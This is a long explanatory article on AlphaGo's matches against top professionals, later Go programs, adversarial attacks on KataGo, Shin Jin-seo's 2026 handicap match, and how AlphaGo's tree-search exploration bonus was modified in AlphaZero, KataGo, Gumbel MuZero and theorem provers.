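| AlphaGo's estimate | 56% | over 70% | 76% | 84% | 86% | 92% |

To people watching, AlphaGo seemed to blunder in the bottom right corner between moves 48 and 58, where it lost a group of stones that many commentators thought it could have saved. Redmond compared the mistake to the one in the fourth game, and Hassabis afterwards called it a bad one. Fan Hui, who had access to the data, found that the program's estimate barely changed during these moves. He agreed that a human looking for the best move would call AlphaGo's choice foolish. But a few moves later, the lost stones helped AlphaGo make a large gain along the bottom edge.

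A steady estimate does not prove that AlphaGo was right, because its estimate also stayed steady for eight moves in the fourth game while its position collapsed. This time the result matched the estimate. Fan thinks that Lee's worst mistake was move 79, when he made a small group safe instead of running into the centre. AlphaGo's analysis favoured running into the centre and showed no clear winner after that move.

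Both players ran into overtime during a very long endgame. The commentators called the game close until near the end, and Lee was about two and a half points behind when he resigned at move 280. AlphaGo had estimated its chance of winning at above 90% for almost half the game. Both assessments can be right, because even a small lead makes a win nearly certain if the program can hold on to it.

Google gave the prize money to charities and Go organisations, and the Korean Go association awarded AlphaGo an honorary 9-dan rank. Lee was not convinced that the program was the better player, and said it was "still at a level that can be challenged by humans" (Janjevic, 2016, *AlphaGo wins final match in duel against Lee*).

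## What did the victories over top players show, and how has that judgement held up?

AlphaGo's supporters drew two conclusions from its win in Seoul. One was that a computer had reached a goal that experts had thought was at least ten years away until AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, according to a Fortune report published during the match. The other was that combining trained networks with tree search might reach human level in other fields that had seemed out of reach, a hope Silver and colleagues had expressed at the end of their paper.

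There were also reasons for doubt. AlphaGo had beaten only one of the world's leading players, in a match of only five games. It ran on far more hardware than most researchers could afford. And Go is a closed game with completely specified rules, unlike most real problems.

### How much can five games prove?

Two equally strong players each have about a 19% chance of winning at least four games out of five. AlphaGo won 4–1, which gives a 95% confidence interval for its true win rate of 28% to over 99%. The match therefore made it likely that AlphaGo was the stronger player, but did not establish that it was stronger or by how much.

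Lee Sedol himself raised the problem of judging AlphaGo by a single opponent when he said that he had lost but mankind had not. He had also prepared for a different kind of match. In *8 years later*, he writes that he had thought the invitation was for a casual experiment. Another professional, or Lee with more practice against the program, might have done better.

More games could settle these doubts but not the objection about perfect rules, because every part of AlphaGo depended on such rules. The search had to know exactly which position followed from each move. The value network learned from 30 million games that could be lost without harm, and each ended with an indisputable result. Doctors and engineers have none of these advantages. Later programs tested how far the method extends beyond Go.

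### Sixty wins online

On 29 December 2016, an account called Magister, soon renamed Master, began playing professionals on the Tygem server. It later moved to the FoxGo server. It played about ten games a day with hardly a break, so many people suspected it was a program. By 4 January it had won 60 games and lost none. Gu Li had offered 100,000 yuan to the first person to beat it. After the 59th win, Aja Huang revealed that he had been operating the account, and Hassabis confirmed that it was a new version of AlphaGo.

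Its opponents were more than 40 professionals, including most of the world's best. Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, lost to it three times, and Park Junghwan of South Korea lost five times. Forty-five games ended in resignation and one on time, and the other 14 were decided by counting points. AlphaGo won two of those by half a point, but it did not try to win by a large margin, so the close scores don't mean that the players nearly won. In two other games, Huang accidentally entered a move the program had not chosen, and it still won both.

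Sixty straight wins are much stronger evidence than a 4–1 result. If the professionals had a 5% chance of winning each game, they would lose all 60 less than 5% of the time, so their average chance was probably lower than that. This corresponds to a lead of at least 500 Elo points for the program. But nearly all the games were fast, with at most one minute of main time and then 20 or 30 seconds a move. Nie Weiping, a 64-year-old former champion, got a minute a move out of respect for his age. People make more mistakes at this pace, and it probably affects them more than a program.

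### The match against Ke Jie

In May 2017, Ke Jie, who had led the world rankings since late 2014, played a slower three-game match against AlphaGo in Wuzhen, China.

| Game | Date | Black | Result | Moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 May | Ke Jie | AlphaGo by half a point | 289 |
| 2 | 25 May | AlphaGo | AlphaGo by resignation | 155 |
| 3 | 27 May | AlphaGo | AlphaGo by resignation | 209 |

About an hour into the second game, Hassabis wrote that, by AlphaGo's evaluation, Ke was playing perfectly. Ke later lost ground in the lower part of the board. He still had about 32 minutes left when he resigned the third game, so time pressure does not explain that defeat. At the same event, AlphaGo also beat a team of five professionals who chose their moves together.

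This version, known as AlphaGo Master, ran on a single machine with four TPUs, while the version that beat Lee had used 48. Its Elo rating was 4,858, more than 1,100 points above the old version's, so computing power alone cannot account for its strength. DeepMind also put the difference at three handicap stones. Both figures come from games between related programs, so the earlier caution about such ratings applies here.

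Within 14 months of the Seoul match, no professional could compete with AlphaGo. The later victories show that Lee had not lost because of his own weaknesses or lack of preparation. They do not show how strong the 2016 program was, because a different and much stronger version won them. The 2016 program may have been only a little better than Lee.

AlphaGo retired after the match in Wuzhen, but other companies soon had strong programs. In January 2019, HanDol, a program from the South Korean games company NHN, beat Shin Jin-seo, the 18-year-old national champion and the last of five leading Korean professionals it played. According to Aju News, Shin said that there had been "a big difference in judgment" and that his generation would find it hard to win even if they worked at it.

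### What happened to human play

Ke Jie said after his online losses that computers had shown that thousands of years of human tactics were completely wrong. Professionals began to study the programs' moves. In one online game, for example, Master invaded a corner at the 3-3 point, three lines from both edges, much earlier than players were used to. At the end of 2017 DeepMind released a teaching tool that gave AlphaGo's estimates of the winning chances for about 6,000 openings taken from 230,000 human games.

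It was unclear whether people would learn much from this, because a program displays its top-ranked moves and its estimate of who will win, but no reasons for either. According to City University of Hong Kong, research by one of its business scholars and his colleagues began with the question of whether people can learn from such a "black box".

Minkyu Shin and three co-authors published the main study in 2023. They analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. For each move, they used a modern Go program to compare the player's winning chances after that move with those after the program's own choice. If the program's move would give a 55% chance of winning and the player's move gives 52%, the player has lost three percentage points. The comparison required 58 billion simulated positions, about 10,000 for each move.

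Professionals made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs appeared. They also played more novel moves, meaning moves not seen in the same situation in earlier games, and these moves became associated with better decisions than before. Shin and his co-authors suggest that the programs encouraged players to abandon traditional strategies and explore, which may have improved their play.

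The study has two limitations. First, it judges players by how closely their results match a program's, and many of those players had trained with similar programs. Someone who memorises a computer's opening moves will score well while those moves last, even without understanding them. Second, all professionals gained access to the programs at about the same time, so there was no comparison group. Better training or a stronger generation of players could account for part of the improvement.

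*AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) uses a different measure, called tension, which is based on how KataGo's predictions of who will end up owning each point on the board change when the position is altered slightly. The measure hardly varied when KataGo searched for anywhere from 20 to 200 visits a position. This rules out one source of error, but the check used games that KataGo had played against itself, and it could not reveal a misjudgement that KataGo makes however long it searches.

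For some professionals, the change made Go less appealing. Lee Sedol retired in November 2019, saying that even if he became the best player there would be "an entity that cannot be defeated". He later said that losing to AI had felt like the collapse of his world and that he had stopped enjoying Go. AI may not have been his only reason for retiring. He had already announced in February 2013 that he planned to retire within three years, and by 2019 he had been a professional for 24 years.

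In a 2024 interview reported in The Asia Business Daily's *It Felt Like Playing Tennis Against a Wall*, Lee compared learning Go from AI to looking at the answer sheet. Lee Changho, the only player with more international titles than Lee, made a similar point when the two men spoke at UNIST, a South Korean university. According to UNIST's *Beyond the Answer*, he said that seeing the correct move is different from understanding the process behind it. The 2023 study scores only the moves, so it cannot distinguish players who understand that process from those who have only seen the correct move.

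### How weak players can beat strong programs

A program can beat all the best professionals and still have serious weaknesses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang and colleagues trained a program, called the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. It learned by playing against a copy of KataGo that did not learn. The adversary plays Go badly, and amateurs can beat it.

Its most successful method is the cyclic attack. The adversary leads KataGo into building a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring from the outside. KataGo treats the ring as safe and plays elsewhere until it can no longer save the ring. The ring is usually so large that its capture decides the game.

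KataGo's developers responded by adding such positions to its training games. This stopped the original attack, but new versions of the adversary found ways around the defence. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports the later results in this table:

| KataGo network | Attack | Visits per move by KataGo | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defence | original | 1 | 1,048 of 1,048 |
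| 2022, no defence | original | 4,096 | 973 of 1,000 |
| May 2023, with defence | original | 1 | 118 of 2,000 |
| May 2023, with defence | original | 600 | 0 of 400 |
| December 2023, with defence | retrained | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024, with further defence | retrained again | 65,536 | 56% |

The defence made the attacks less reliable but did not remove the weakness. No later attack matched the first one's 97% win rate at 4,096 visits. However, one retrained adversary moved the ring from the corner of the board to the middle of one side and won a game against a KataGo that used 100,000 visits a move.

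KataGo also loses less often to any given attack when it searches more, although extra search helps much less against some attacks than others. Even with 65,536 visits a move, it lost more than half its games against the newest adversary.

The selection rule probably explains why search helps so little. If the value network rates the ring as safe, a move that protects it gets a low value because it seems to waste a turn. The move probably has a low prior too, so it gets few visits. The search detects the danger only when it looks far enough ahead to reach the capture, and by then the ring may be lost. Something similar may have happened in the fourth game in Seoul, when AlphaGo's estimate stayed high for eight moves after its mistake.

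People can use the attack too. In early 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of Wang's co-authors, beat KataGo in 14 of 15 games without a handicap or a computer's help during play. In The Asia Business Daily's *Human Go Player Defeated Completely by AI*, whose English headline reverses the result, the computer scientist Stuart Russell takes the win as a sign of a fundamental defect in deep learning. He says AI understands only particular situations from past data and cannot generalise.

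Almost every game of Go soon reaches a position that no one has seen before, and the programs play these positions better than any professional. They generalise well to positions that arise when both sides try to play good moves. The ring rarely comes up in such games, so KataGo had seen few examples of it in training. The failure is still serious, because Go has perfect rules and allows unlimited practice, which should make gaps in experience easiest to fill.

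Nobody has tested the attack on AlphaGo, which DeepMind never released. AlphaGo's record against professionals, who were trying to play well, is little evidence of how it would do against someone looking for a flaw.

### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

In July 2026, seven years after his loss to HanDol, Shin Jin-seo played a three-game match against KataGo in Seoul. He was now the world's top-ranked player. He lost the first game badly and won the other two:

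| Game | Date | Winner | Result | Moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 July | KataGo | resignation | 245 |
| 2 | 19 July | Shin Jin-seo | 4.5 points | 290 or 299 |
| 3 | 21 July | Shin Jin-seo | 11.5 points | 221 |

(Reports disagree about the length of the second game. 천 (2026), in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*, gives 290 moves, and 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) gives 299.)

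Shin had a two-stone handicap in all three games. A photo caption from the news agency Yonhap in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (강, 2026) describes the whole series as a two-stone handicap match, and the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报 confirms that the second game kept the rule from the first.

The newspaper values this head start at about 17 points. The Chinese news site 观察者网 (*受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI*, 2026) gives Shin's lead at the start of the third game as 18.5 points, with a 99% chance of winning. Between players of equal strength, a lead that large would normally decide the game.

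The time limits also favoured Shin. He had five hours for each game and then 30 seconds a move, while KataGo had to play every move within 20 seconds. In the third game, this gave KataGo at most about 37 minutes, an eighth of Shin's five hours. KataGo also had to stop calculating while Shin was thinking, whereas AlphaGo had been allowed to calculate during Lee's turns.

Shin planned his games around keeping his lead. In the second game he opened with a long, well-studied sequence that settled a large part of the board early and left KataGo less room to catch up. KataGo fought back in the middle of the game, and Shin said afterwards that at one point he had thought he was losing. In the third game he avoided complicated fights, attacked at move 80 and turned the stones he gained in the centre into territory.

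The final scores suggest what would have happened without the handicap. Shin's lead shrank from about 17 points to 4.5 in the second game, and from 18.5 to 11.5 in the third. If he had started level and lost the same number of points, he would have lost the two games by about 12 and 7 points. This estimate is rough because a player with a large lead often gives up a few points for safety, and an even game would have developed differently.

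Winning with two stones was still an achievement. KataGo had beaten other professionals overwhelmingly at this handicap, according to the South Korean newspaper Chosun Ilbo, and most people in the Go world thought that Shin would do well to win a single game. Lee Sedol had said in March that he had lost to AI even with two stones, as Korea JoongAng Daily's *Can't stop AI in Go* reports. (He also said that he had never played an even game against AI since retiring, though he had played and lost one against HanDol in December 2019. In the same match he won one of two games with a two-stone handicap.)

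The result suggests that two stones and the longer thinking time roughly made up the difference between KataGo and the best human player, though three games are too few to measure it precisely. The program now gives the handicap, whereas in 2014 a professional gave Crazy Stone four stones and lost.

Some coverage left out the handicap. 권 (2026), in *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다*, presents the match as a comeback for human intelligence ten years after AlphaGo and doesn't mention the handicap in the headline or summary. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* also omits it from the headline, and the article calls Shin the first human to defeat KataGo, although Pelrine had done that more than three years earlier in even games. The South Korean report on the second game was more careful, calling Shin the first professional to beat KataGo in an official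 game and noting that he had a two-stone handicap.

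## How has the bonus been changed since, and where is it used now?

AlphaGo's successors kept the form of its exploration bonus, which is a constant times the prior times the square root of the position's visits, divided by one plus the move's own visits. Their designers changed the constant, the treatment of the root and how the networks learn from the search. They made most of these changes because, from 2017 on, the programs trained their networks on the search's visit counts, so the selection rule also determined what the networks learned.

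### AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero, which Silver and colleagues described in a 2017 paper, learned Go without any human games but kept almost the same selection rule as AlphaGo. They started with a network with random weights, let the program play against itself with 1,600 simulations a move, and trained the network on the games. A single network supplied both the priors and the value of a position. Its input was the stones on the board now and over the last few moves, plus the colour to play. The search no longer used rollouts, so a move's Q became the average of the network's evaluations below it in the tree. The search also added every leaf to the tree on the first visit, while AlphaGo did so only after about 40 visits.

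For each position, the network's move probabilities p were trained towards the search's shares of visits, π, and its value v towards the result of the game, z. Apart from a small penalty on large weights, training minimised

$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi(a)\,\log p(a)$$

A search usually chooses better moves than the network does alone. The network learns to imitate the search, and its improved priors then make the next search stronger.

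This loop can go wrong for moves that the search never visits. Their share of the visits is zero, so training lowers their priors, which makes the next search even less likely to try them. Silver and colleagues therefore added random noise to the priors at the root during self-play:

$$P(s,a) = 0.75\,p_a + 0.25\,\eta_a$$

The numbers η come from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter 0.03. They add up to 1, and most of the total falls on a few moves. With about 360 legal moves, roughly seven get at least 0.01 added to their prior. In the earlier examples, with c at 5, a move with a prior of 0.0001 was first tried after 58,000 visits, and a move with a prior of 0.01 after 120. With the noise, a given move that 1,600 simulations would otherwise never reach can be tried in about one search in fifty.

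AlphaGo Zero overtook the version that had beaten Lee Sedol after 36 hours of training. After 72 hours it played that version under the conditions of the Seoul match and won 100–0, using 4 TPUs against 48. The team then trained a network twice as deep for 40 days, and compared the versions at five seconds a move:

| Version | Elo |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, 40-day run | 5185 |
| AlphaGo Master (60–0 online) | 4858 |
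| AlphaGo Lee (Seoul) | 3739 |
| AlphaGo Fan (October 2015) | 3144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | 3055 |

In a separate match with two hours a side, the 40-day version beat Master 89–11, close to the 87% win rate that the ratings imply. The team included the results against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol when calculating the ratings, because ratings based only on games between AlphaGo versions were unrealistically high.

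The strongest version of AlphaGo was rated 2,000 Elo points above the weakest, yet the bonus formula stayed essentially the same, although the team retuned its constants. Better networks explain much of the gain. Silver and colleagues trained several network designs on the same games and tested each in AlphaGo Zero's search. Using a residual network, in which layers pass their input on alongside their output, added over 600 points, and merging the policy and value networks added about 600 more. Search was still important, adding 2,130 points to the final network's rating.

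### A constant that grows

AlphaZero used the same approach for chess and shogi as well as Go. Silver and colleagues (2018) replaced the alpha-beta search that chess programs normally use with Monte Carlo tree search. The constant c now depended on the number of visits to the position:

$$c(s) = c_1 + \ln\frac{1 + c_2 + N(s)}{c_2}$$

with c₁ = 1.25 and c₂ = 19,652. MuZero, the next program in the line, has the same formula and constants.

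| Visits to the position | 800 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c | 1.29 | 1.66 | 3.06 | 5.20 |

These values assume that Q runs from 0 to 1. They would be twice as large on AlphaGo's scale of −1 to 1, which is why the chess program in *Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero* (2020) starts at 2.5. On that scale, AlphaZero explores about half as much as the 2015 version of AlphaGo in a short search, but more after about 49,000 visits.

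So the bonus again includes a logarithm, as in the classical rule, but it also keeps the square root. If a move gets no new visits while visits to its position rise from 10,000 to 1,000,000, its bonus now becomes 31 times as large, compared with ten times under the square root alone.

DeepMind has said little about why it made this change. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), the MuZero paper, says only that the constants control how much the prior counts relative to the value as visits accumulate. ÚFAL's *NPFL122, Lecture 10* (2021), from a university course in Prague, notes that no experiments support the two constants and that no AlphaZero paper discusses why DeepMind modified the formula. The growth matters in long searches during matches. It can hardly have affected training, where c rose by only 3% over a search of 800 simulations.

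MuZero learns its own model of how a game works, so it can play video games whose rules it has not been given. Scores in these games may run into the thousands, and a bonus of 0.1 would have little effect beside them. MuZero therefore also rescales every Q to a range of 0 to 1, using the lowest and highest values found so far in the tree. If these are 200 and 700, a move worth 600 enters the selection rule as 0.8.

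### KataGo and the training target

Noise at the root does not help if a bad first evaluation puts the search off a good move, the problem that Wu had observed. KataGo therefore forces a minimum number of visits to every root move that the search has tried at least once:

$$n_{\text{forced}} = \sqrt{2\,P(s,a)\,N(s)}$$

A move with a prior of 0.01, after noise, gets at least four visits in a search of 600 visits. This minimum grows only with the square root of the total number of visits, so a bad move's share still shrinks towards zero as the search gets longer.

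Most of these forced visits go to bad moves, and a network trained on the raw counts would learn to recommend those moves. After each search, KataGo removes the forced visits from the training target, except those the ordinary rule would have made anyway. This separates exploring moves from training the network to recognize good ones, whereas AlphaGo Zero used the same visit counts for both.

KataGo surpassed ELF OpenGo, Facebook's replication of AlphaZero, with about 1.4 GPU-years of training, compared with 74 for ELF OpenGo. Forced visits were only one of many changes behind this. Forced visits also helped a different program in *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023), though the paper calls its evidence "not definitive".

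One practical reason to keep AlphaGo's formula, according to Wu, is that the search then visits equally good moves in proportion to their priors, so training on those visits leaves the priors unchanged. Informal tests suggested to Wu that this property is important, and that other formulas can disrupt training even when they make the program play better.

The logarithmic bonus that Müller's colleague Xiao used, cP√(log N / (1 + n)), shows how this could happen. When all moves have equal values, a search with this bonus visits them in proportion to the squares of their priors. Priors of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 produce visit shares of 66%, 24% and 11%. A network trained to match these shares would output them as its new priors, and the next search would give the favourite 87% of the visits. Further rounds would keep raising the favourite's prior without any evidence that it was the better move.

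### Visits as a compromise between value and prior

When the values differ, the visits approximate the compromise between value and prior that Grill and colleagues described in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*. Their derivation starts by rewriting the bonus. Let K be the number of legal moves, and define a move's share of the visits, with one visit added to every move, as

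$$\hat\pi(a) = \frac{1 + N(s,a)}{K + N(s)}$$

Substituting this into AlphaGo's rule turns the score of a move into

$$Q(s,a) + \lambda\,\frac{P(s,a)}{\hat\pi(a)}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{c\,\sqrt{N(s)}}{K + N(s)}$$

The bonus now depends on the ratio of a move's prior probability, which comes from the policy network, to its share of the visits. The bonus is large when that share is smaller than the prior.

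Next, suppose one could divide attention between the moves in any proportions y, and wanted to maximise

$$\sum_a y_a\,Q(s,a) \;-\; \lambda \sum_a P(s,a)\,\ln\frac{P(s,a)}{y_a}$$

The first sum is the expected value of a move drawn with probabilities y. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. It is zero when y equals the priors, and grows without limit as the probability y gives to any move with a positive prior approaches zero.

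As move a's share y_a increases, this objective changes at the rate Q(s,a) + λP(s,a)/y_a. With the actual visit shares in place of y, this rate is exactly AlphaGo's score, so the search gives each visit to the move that raises the objective fastest. At the maximum, the rates are equal for all moves, and solving for y gives the earlier relation between visits, priors and values.

Take three moves whose values have settled, with c at 1.25. The policy network prefers A, but B is better:

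| Move | Prior | Value | Best share at 10 visits | at 100 | at 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 46% | 36% | 6% |
| B | 0.3 | 0.6 | 40% | 55% | 93% |
| C | 0.2 | 0.4 | 14% | 9% | 1% |

The square root appears only in λ, which sets how much the prior counts, and it makes λ fall roughly as 1/√N. If a fixed number replaced √N, λ would fall as 1/N, and the prior would lose its influence very quickly. If N replaced √N, λ would never approach zero, and the search would never settle on the best move. Grill and colleagues say that similar choices in bandit theory may justify the 1/√N rate.

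AlphaGo's choice of √N looks less arbitrary when compared with UCT. The same analysis, applied to UCT with a prior added under the square root, gives a λ of c√(ln N / (K + N)), which also falls as 1/√N apart from the logarithm. AlphaGo's rule divides its bonus by the move's visits, so it needs √N in the numerator to relax the prior at about the same rate as UCT, which divides by the square root of the visits and needs only a logarithm. The two rules differ more in the penalty. UCT's stays finite when a move gets no visits, whereas AlphaGo's becomes infinite, so AlphaGo's rule pushes the search back to neglected moves more strongly.

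This explains why the parts of the formula fit together, but it does not show that the square root is the best choice, because other rates would also make the prior's influence fade.

Grill and colleagues also used the exact solution in place of the visit counts. In Ms. Pac-Man, a scaled-down MuZero with this change learned much better than the original at 5 simulations a move. With about 24 or more, the two performed similarly. At 5 simulations, most of the gain came from using the exact solution as the training target. At 50, the gain was smaller and came from using it to select moves inside the tree, where most positions have few visits even in a long search.

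### Gumbel MuZero

With few simulations, AlphaZero's search can make the policy worse. *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with three moves, whose priors are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and whose true values are 0, 0 and 1. A player who draws a move from the priors scores 0.2 on average. A search with two simulations that examines the two moves with the highest priors finds that both are worth 0 and plays one of them, so it scores 0.

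Without noise, AlphaZero's rule behaves this way. After one visit to the first move, the bonuses are proportional to 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2, so the second visit goes to the second move. Noise may lead the search to try the third move, but it may also steer the search away from a good one.

AlphaZero makes this worse by scoring untried moves as 0 on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means a certain loss. In AlphaGo, 0 was the middle of the scale. In an even position where the move with the highest prior has nearly all the rest of the prior, AlphaZero first tries a move with a prior of 0.01 after about 1,600 visits, twice the length of a training search.

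Danihelka and colleagues replaced the rule at the root with a different procedure:

1. For each move, draw a random number g(a) from the Gumbel distribution and add it to the logarithm of the prior. The move with the highest sum is a random draw from the priors, and the m highest are a draw of m different moves.
2. Divide the simulations among these m moves by Sequential Halving. With 16 moves and 200 simulations, each of four rounds has 50 simulations. The 16 moves get about three visits each, the better half get about six more, and so on until two moves get 25 each.
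3. Of the moves that remain, play the one with the highest g(a) + ln P(a) + σ(Q(a)), where σ is a function that increases with Q.

The guarantee comes from using the same random numbers in the first and last steps. Without σ, the procedure would play a random draw from the priors. Adding σ can change that choice only in favour of a move with a higher Q. If the values are correct, the result is therefore at least as good on average as the policy network. In the example with three moves, two simulations include the third move 49% of the time, which raises the average score from 0.2 to about 0.49.

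Sequential Halving suits the root better than a rule built to limit regret, because only the final choice of move matters there. A gambler pays for every play on a poor machine, but a program that simulates a bad move at the root loses only time. Simulating bad moves deeper in the tree can do more harm, because their results enter the averages of the positions above.

Gumbel MuZero also changed the training target. It uses an estimate of the policy's average value for moves that the search did not visit, so training no longer lowers their priors merely because the search did not reach them.

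On a 9 by 9 Go board, MuZero failed to learn with 16 or fewer simulations per move, while Gumbel MuZero learned reliably with two. In Ms. Pac-Man, MuZero failed with four or fewer, and Gumbel MuZero again needed only two. On the full Go board with 400 simulations, Gumbel MuZero matched or exceeded MuZero. The advantage is mainly in short searches, and Danihelka and colleagues say that AlphaZero works well with many simulations. Their standard version also keeps MuZero's rule everywhere below the root, so most choices in the tree still use AlphaGo's bonus.

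### Taking the spread of results into account

AlphaGo's bonus depends on how often the search has tried a move, but not on how much the results varied. If 100 evaluations of a move were all close to 0.6, its average is more reliable than if they ranged from 0 to 1. The modified rule that Weichart tested in Animal Shogi, called PUCT-V, takes this into account. Its bonus is

$$c_1\,P\,\hat\sigma\,\frac{\sqrt N}{1+n} + c_2\,P\,\frac{\ln N}{1+n}$$

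where σ̂ is the standard deviation of the move's results, n its visits and N the visits to the position. The constants are √2 and 3. The second term keeps the bonus above zero when the first few results happen to agree. For a move with a prior of 0.2 and 99 of 10,000 visits, the bonus is 0.20 if σ̂ is 0.5 and 0.08 if it is 0.1.

Weichart trained programs on MinAtar, a set of simplified video games, with 64 simulations a move. PUCT-V did better than AlphaGo's rule on two games with random events, Asterix and Seaquest, and about equally well on the deterministic ones. It took no measurable extra time. The trained networks played the test games without search, so the results show that PUCT-V produces better training data but don't show whether it chooses better moves in a match.

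*Uncertainty-Guided Exploration for Efficient AlphaZero Training* also uses uncertainty to direct exploration, but it changes where self-play games branch off.

### Where the rule is in use now

In games, AlphaGo's rule is still the default. In 2024, Cazenave called PUCT the current standard algorithm for Monte Carlo tree search. *OptionZero* (2025), which extends MuZero to plan with learned sequences of actions, gives the formula with AlphaGo's square root and a constant c. The text *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (August 2026) gives the same formula as a common form of MuZero's rule.

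The rule is harder to trace in systems that search for mathematical proofs. These systems work in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A position is a statement still to be proved, and a move is a tactic, a command that transforms the statement or splits it into parts. AlphaGo's formula can't be applied directly because it needs a finite list of moves with a prior for each, and a language model can write an unlimited number of tactics.

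DeepMind had run into this problem in control tasks. *Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces* (2021) samples a limited number of actions and searches only those. It keeps AlphaGo's bonus but replaces the prior π with (β̂/β)π, where β is the probability of sampling an action and β̂ is its share of the samples drawn. If the samples come from the policy itself, β equals π and the new prior is β̂. An action that makes up six of ten samples then gets a prior of 0.6.

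AlphaProof, DeepMind's prover, has the clearest connection to AlphaGo. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, and the team includes David Silver and Aja Huang, who placed AlphaGo's stones in Seoul. Together with a geometry program, AlphaProof solved four of the six problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (Nature Asia, 2025). According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), its tree search is adapted from AlphaZero's, and the visit counts at the root give an improved policy. One adaptation concerns tactics that split a statement into several parts, because a proof needs every part to be proved, whereas a Go player needs only one good move.

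*Aristotle* (2025) describes another Lean prover, which uses a language model to propose tactics and estimate the value of a position. Its search is "in the spirit of" AlphaZero and considers more tactics at a position as the search goes on. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) places AlphaProof in a longer line of provers that combine trained policies with tree search. *Reap* (November 2026) continues work on Monte Carlo proof search with a lightweight model.

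A theorem prover that resembles AlphaZero does not necessarily use AlphaGo's bonus. It can adopt the value network, the search tree and the training on visit counts but select tactics by another rule, as Gumbel MuZero does when selecting moves at the root.
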